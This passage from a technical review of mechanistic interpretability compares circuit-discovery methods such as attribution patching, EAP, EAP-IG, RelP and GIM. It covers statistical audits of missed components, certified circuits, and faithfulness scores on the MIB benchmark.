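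Welch's test also assumes that the group averages are roughly normal. Kramár and colleagues found in their data that the changes in score tended to be close to normal, without much skew. They note that a bootstrap test, which resamples the data instead of assuming a distribution, might be more reliable but would take more compute.

Skew is most likely when one component has a far larger effect than the others. Suppose a verified component has an effect of 1 and each component goes into 1% of 10,000 subsets. A missed component then appears in about 100 subsets, and there is a 37% chance that none of them also contains the verified one. If so, the missed component's estimate is 0.01 too low. Its standard error is also too small, because the 100 subsets lack the variation that the verified component causes in the others. Leaving verified components out of the subsets also prevents this problem.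 Even without that step, the final bound is partly protected because it uses the highest limit, and chance will have made the estimates for other components too high.

On a distribution of prompts, the bound applies to a component's average effect. A component whose positive and negative effects cancel across prompts can therefore pass the test at any θ, even if it matters on every prompt.

### Auditing a random sample

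A simpler check is to measure a random sample of the unmeasured components by activation patching, one at a time. This does not assume additivity or normality, because the researcher measures each component's true effect directly.

Suppose a researcher measures 300 randomly chosen components and finds that all have effects below θ. If a share q of the unmeasured components had effects of θ or more, the chance of drawing 300 without finding any would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 0.99%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unmeasured components have effects that large. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same bound.

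| Components audited, all below θ | 95% limit on the share at or above θ | Limit for 100,000 unmeasured components |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |

An audit of 300 is therefore compatible with almost 1,000 misses, far more than the few dozen important components the researcher is looking for. If one of the 300 has an effect above θ, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To rule out even one miss with 95% confidence, the researcher would have to measure 95,000 of the 100,000.

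The audit bounds how many components AtP has missed, and random subsets bound how large the effect of any one of them can be, so each method can miss a problem that the other would find. If one component among 100,000 has an effect of 5, an audit of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. With 10,000 random subsets at p = 1%, about 100 would contain it, and their average would differ from that of the other subsets by roughly 5. But if 1,000 of the 100,000 components each have an effect of 0.03, a bound of 0.068 on the largest effect is correct but does not reveal them. An audit of 300 with θ = 0.02 would find at least one of them 95% of the time.

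Zhang and colleagues take a similar random sample, but they use it to correct AtP's estimates instead of to look for misses. They divide a layer's neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their AtP scores and measure the same number from each. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons were enough for their correction, which depends on the typical error, but would be weak as an audit. Even if all 64 neurons had small effects, up to 4.6% of the layer (about 650 neurons in Gemma-2-9B) could still have large ones. Zhang and colleagues judge the remaining errors by comparing their estimates with measurements of every neuron instead of using a statistical bound.

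### What a certified circuit guarantees

A different kind of guarantee concerns how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with any method that selects components or edges from a set of prompts. They delete each prompt with a fixed probability, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify that an edge is in the circuit if they can be confident that the method selects it in more than a share τ of such runs, and that it is out if the method rejects it in more than that share. They don't certify the remaining edges, and leave them out of the circuit too.

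The certificate holds for any set of prompts that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or replacements, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

For IOI in GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the selection method, they set τ to 0.90 and the deletion probability to 0.95, which gives an r of 9. Across their language experiments, r ranges from 8 to 59, with 99.9% confidence.

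They state that a certified decision stays the same after up to r edits, but their proof supports a slightly weaker claim. Nine edits can change the share of runs that select an edge by at most 1 − 0.95⁹, or 0.37. An edge that starts just above 0.90 therefore stays above 0.53. Most runs would still select it, but its share could fall below τ, so a researcher who repeated the whole procedure on the edited prompts might not certify it again.

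The larger values of r also come from very small samples of prompts. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per task to find the language circuits, and a deletion probability of 0.99 leaves one prompt on average. An r of 42 or more therefore mainly reflects how consistently EAP-IG selects an edge from very few prompts.

Unlike the bound from random subsets, these certificates need a correction for multiple tests, because each edge gets a separate claim that could be wrong. GPT-2 small has 32,491 candidate edges in this study. If all their selection rates were at the threshold, an error rate of 0.1% per edge would produce about 32 false certificates. Anani and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidate edges.

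A certificate doesn't show that an edge's score is accurate. If EAP-IG underestimates an important edge on every prompt, almost every run will reject that edge, and the procedure will certify that it is outside the circuit. Certification can remove edges that got in because of a few unusual prompts, and this seems to make circuits smaller. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the full model's accuracy with 13% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and deletion probability and reported the most accurate one for each task, choosing the smaller circuit in a tie.

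Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a circuit's behaviour rather than its stability. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a neural network verifier (a program that proves limits on a network's outputs) to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof can cover every input within some distance of a given image, or every value the patched components could take over such a range of inputs. Such a certificate would reveal an omission that changed the output by more than the tolerance, which neither verifying the top scores nor a stability certificate can do. But it requires a proof about the whole network, and Hadad and colleagues tested it only on vision models. Anani and colleagues point out that relying on exact verifiers limits the approach to small models and simple image datasets, such as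 handwritten digits and traffic signs.

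## Whether closer agreement gives more faithful circuits

Researchers often rank components to build a circuit, so a ranking's practical value depends on how faithfully the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The evidence is mixed on whether scores closer to activation patching's give more faithful circuits, partly because activation patching itself doesn't always select the most faithful circuit.

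### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn edge scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues do with EAP. But some of these edges may be useless. If the circuit includes none of a head's incoming edges, the head receives only corrupted inputs, so keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov avoid part of this problem with a greedy search that starts from the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. This gives every edge a route to the output. Some components may still have no route from the input, so Hanna and colleagues delete them before testing the circuit.

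To measure faithfulness, they run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. The edges inside the circuit carry whatever the earlier component computes during this mixed run. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's output score, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3.05 has a faithfulness of 0.80. (Here b′ is close to zero because the corrupted prompt brings in a third name, which leaves the model with almost no preference between the original two.)

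A circuit with 1% of the edges therefore runs with the other 99% corrupted, whereas activation patching corrupts one edge and leaves the rest clean. An edge that matters a lot in one situation can hardly matter in the other.

### Recovering known circuits

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They compared it with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting it if the output barely changes. For each method, they varied the cut-off and plotted the share of the known circuit's edges that it kept against the share of other edges that it kept. For a ranking such as EAP's, the area under this curve is the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it.

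The three tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. EAP had the largest area on two of them. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move. EAP also had the largest area on average, even though its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects on the docstring task.

These findings are compatible because the recovery test depends only on whether circuit edges rank above the others, not on the sizes of the scores. ACDC also doesn't measure the true effect of patching an edge alone, since it patches each edge after deleting others. Syed and colleagues ranked edges by their individual true effects only on the docstring task. Measurement still helped on that task, where running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept recovered the circuit better than EAP alone.

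Recovering a known circuit does not guarantee faithfulness, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still lack an edge they need. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%.

### EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching in GPT-2 small

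Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching scores. For EAP-IG, they took gradients at five points as the prompt's embeddings moved from corrupted to clean. On six tasks, they tested circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, going up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They wanted circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges.

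| Task | Example and answer | EAP and EAP-IG | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → Mary | Both level off at 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → she | Both exceed 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or later | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
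| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" → Albania | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear advantage |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → are | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoids EAP's failure |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" → gems | EAP-IG much better | Worse than EAP-IG with KL divergence |

The activation patching circuits are the ones EAP would find if its estimates had no error. If estimation error were the only obstacle to faithfulness, these circuits should do at least as well as the others on every task. They do much better on IOI, but only when the score is the logit difference, and somewhat better on gender bias. But on hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and activation patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may do so well because it leaves out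 heads that work against the right answer.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks when both methods used the task's own score. The same pattern held in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where the tests used 100 examples per task and did not include activation patching.

EAP-IG also agrees better with activation patching on some measures, but not all. Its Pearson correlation with the true effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than EAP's. But EAP had the higher Kendall correlation, so its complete ranking of edges was closer to the one from activation patching. EAP-IG's top n edges generally overlapped more with activation patching's top n than EAP's did only when n was below about 50.

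The Kendall result shows that a better rank correlation over all edges can go with a less faithful circuit. It doesn't show that closer agreement is useless, because the coefficient mostly reflects the order of unimportant components, as it does for attention heads. Only 0.3% of all pairs of edges include one of the top 50.

Overlap with the activation patching circuit is a more misleading guide to faithfulness on the subject–verb agreement task. At 250 edges, the EAP and EAP-IG circuits share about the same number of components and edges with the activation patching circuit, and at larger sizes EAP's shares more. Yet at 250 edges EAP's circuit is far less faithful than the other two. Hanna and colleagues attribute this largely to one edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which activation patching and EAP-IG score highly but EAP does not. Without that edge, many of the heads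 EAP selects have no path from the input. At 100 and 200 edges, removing those heads leaves an empty circuit.

This is a false negative in a part of the model where AtP is often inaccurate. Better agreement on that one edge would have helped, but overlap counts it the same as any other miss.

### Perfect agreement and an empty circuit

Even perfect agreement with activation patching can produce a useless circuit. Suppose the output score depends on two components:

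M = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. M is 1 if either component is 1, so either can substitute for the other.

| x₁ | x₂ | M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching x₁ alone moves the model from the first row to the second and leaves M unchanged, so its true effect is 0. The true effect of x₂ is also 0. The slope of M with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 on the clean prompt, so AtP also gives both components a score of 0. The two methods agree exactly, but a researcher using either one would drop both components, and the empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.

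If both components move together from 0 to 1, with t as their shared value, the slope for each is 1 − t, which averages ½ over the path. Corrupting a component changes it by −1, so each gets a score of −0.5. The scores add up to −1, the full effect of corrupting both, and a researcher who uses them keeps both components. Averaging the slopes at EAP-IG's five points, t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, gives each component a score of −0.4, which is less exact but enough to select both. Averaging the slopes at just the two ends gives −0.5. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found that such an average matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

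EAP-IG succeeds here because it moves the components together. If x₁ moved alone while x₂ stayed at 1, the slope would be 0 along the whole path, so the score would also be 0. Zhang and Wang likewise distinguish integrating gradients along one component's own path, which gives its exact effect, from moving all the components together, which mixes in their interactions. A second-order correction for x₁ alone would not help either, because M is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed.

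Denoising would find both components, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two components that can each produce the behaviour alone. ACDC would delete x₁, since this changes nothing, but keep x₂, since deleting it as well would destroy the behaviour. The resulting circuit would be faithful and half the size of EAP-IG's.

Real models also contain this sort of redundancy, as the backup heads show, but Hanna and colleagues did not test how much of EAP-IG's advantage comes from it. On subject–verb agreement, the underestimated edge is enough to explain that advantage.

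### How the main benchmark scores circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks and models. Its circuit track uses IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

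Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it against size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the benchmark's two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The two measures also use different circuits, because the evaluation selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

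A circuit selected for CPR can leave out edges that hurt performance, so its output can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model's does. CPR therefore often exceeds 1. A CPR of 2 means the circuits' average faithfulness is 2, which is a poor match to the model's behaviour if the aim is to explain it. CMD counts this overshoot as an error, so it is closer to the ordinary meaning of faithfulness.

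Both measures give little weight to small circuits. Half of the area lies above 50% of the edges, and only 2% lies below 2% of the edges, the upper limit of Hanna and colleagues' target. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% onwards, joining these points with straight lines would give a CMD of 0.034. Zhang and Wang report almost the same value, 0.035, for EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method can therefore get a good CMD even if its circuits fail completely at the sizes that researchers most want to interpret.

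### Exact scores and corrected scores on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on this benchmark. Its CPR table includes circuits from exact activation patching of edges in three settings. Exact patching beat EAP-IG in only one of them. It beat EAP in two and tied with it in the third.

Zhang and Wang used the same benchmark to test whether corrections to AtP improve circuits. Their multi-step method divides the patch into five smaller steps and adds a second-order correction at each one. It estimates the true effect of patching each edge alone, so it tests more directly whether closer agreement helps. They report results for the six settings without Llama for which they completed the calculations. The "exact" column below comes from Arad and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang and Wang.

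| Task and model | CPR: EAP | EAP-IG | Multi-step | Exact | CMD: EAP | EAP-IG | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.30 | 0.0352 | 0.0321 | 0.0253 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.0407 | 0.0192 | 0.0176 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.0857 | 0.0703 | 0.0270 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | – | 0.0445 | 0.0541 | 0.0544 |
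| MCQA, Gemma-2-2B | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | – | 0.0705 | 0.0779 | 0.0509 |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2-2B | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | – | 0.0368 | 0.0433 | 0.0168 |

The multi-step correction outperforms both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings. The exception is IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where its CPR is higher than EAP's but far below EAP-IG's, and its CMD is higher than both, though only 0.0003 above EAP-IG's. The single-step correction outperforms EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in only two settings, so the multi-step version, which is more accurate, generally gives better circuits too.

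These results are the best evidence that more accurate scores lead to more faithful circuits, but the exact column complicates that conclusion. If the multi-step method improves circuits by approaching the true effects, its CPR should be close to that of exact patching. It is close in GPT-2 small but about 50% higher in the two Qwen settings. The exact circuits were tested on the benchmark's private prompts and the others on its public ones, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since EAP and EAP-IG get almost the same CPR on both. The two studies may have calculated edge effects differently, or the correction may improve circuits for some reason other than closer agreement. Knowing how well the corrected edge scores agree with activation patching would help to settle this, but Zhang and Wang don't report it.

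Their results for attention heads also show that better agreement on components does not always give more faithful circuits. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the multi-step method reduced the error on the top five heads from 16.5% to 6.6%, but this was the only setting where it did not improve on EAP's CMD.

Two teams in the competition also produced better circuits without trying to get closer to the true effects. One averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, which learns through training which edges to keep. The average had a higher CPR than exact patching in all three settings where Arad and colleagues report both. The other team changed how it selected edges from EAP-IG scores. It resampled the prompts, removed edges whose scores kept changing sign, and controlled the share of edges with positive scores. In seven of nine settings, its CPR was higher than that of the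 EAP-IG version that moves the input embeddings. On CMD, it did better in three settings, worse in three and the same in three, to two decimal places. Selection can therefore change a circuit's measured performance even if the scores agree with activation patching no better than before.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP also depends on the measure. The same version of EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 of the competition's settings, but on CMD it is better in four, worse in three and tied in four. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and again tests how well each method ranks the circuit's edges above the rest. EAP does slightly better on this test, scoring 0.73 to EAP-IG's 0.71.

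### Relevance patching and GIM

RelP agrees with activation patching much better than AtP does on MLP outputs and residual streams, so its circuits should be more faithful if agreement matters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on the benchmark's five Llama-3.1-8B tasks. Its CMD, averaged over three runs, was the best on three tasks and second best on the other two. This is consistent with closer agreement giving more faithful circuits, but the study did not measure agreement on the same edges, and it took the competing methods' results from the original benchmark paper.

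Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran their own faithfulness test on sparse-feature circuits, using 300 prompts to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early components often respond to specific words that may not appear in both sets of prompts. AtP's errors are often largest in the early layers, so this test can't show whether correcting those errors gives a more faithful circuit.

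GIM is the clearest example of a method designed for circuits that agrees less well with activation patching. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents it as a state-of-the-art way to locate circuits. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so when a patch lowers one, the others rise and can compensate. GIM removes this compensation from the gradient, which should help it find components that can replace each other, like x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example. But the true effect of patching one component includes the compensation, so GIM's scores can move away from that effect.

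Zhang and Wang found that GIM's scores were usually less accurate than AtP's for the most important attention heads. GIM's error on the top five heads was higher in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Its overlap with the true top five or top ten was lower in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 22 percentage points. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. They conclude that accuracy on single components and faithfulness of edge circuits are distinct objectives. Testing this directly would require measuring both for the same edges, models and prompts.

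The GIM paper also criticizes CMD because it can penalize a method for correctly finding edges with strong negative effects. The method includes these edges because their absolute scores are large, but they lower the circuit's faithfulness and so raise its CMD. The full model contains the same edges along with positive edges that outweigh them, so the penalty falls on circuits that leave those positive edges out. The paper therefore puts its CMD results in an appendix, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD for RelP, which makes GIM and RelP hard to compare.

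### Different circuits that pass similar tests

Two methods can also disagree about which components matter and still both find circuits that the model needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits for six tasks in five models. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.23, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

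Li and Subramani then set each circuit's activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and mix of components. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy more on most tasks, so both methods had found components that mattered. This tests whether the model needs the circuit, but does not show that the circuit could produce the behaviour alone.

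Both methods could still be fairly close to activation patching despite their low correlation with each other. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.36 could both have a correlation as high as 0.82 with a third. Li and Subramani did not run activation patching, so their results don't show which method is closer to it.

They also found that passing such a test is weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG's circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. A method that gives high scores to generally important MLP layers can therefore do well on this test without identifying how the model performs a particular task.

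Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. But they varied greatly between prompts. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits made up only about 4% of a typical circuit.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads without estimating patching effects at all. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses the gradients of the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt. It looks for patterns in these gradients that recur across a task's examples, and gives high scores to heads that contribute strongly to those patterns. The ranking doesn't require corrupted prompts, although the paper still uses them for evaluation.

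To compare rankings, they patched the top K heads together and measured how much of the gap between patching no heads and patching all heads remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, their method matched or beat EAP and EAP-IG. On four of them, it beat every version of EAP they tested within the first ten heads. On IOI, its top ten heads were all in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Two simpler rankings based on the same gradients, one by their size and the other by how consistent their direction was, did worse than the new method and the EAP methods on all six tasks.
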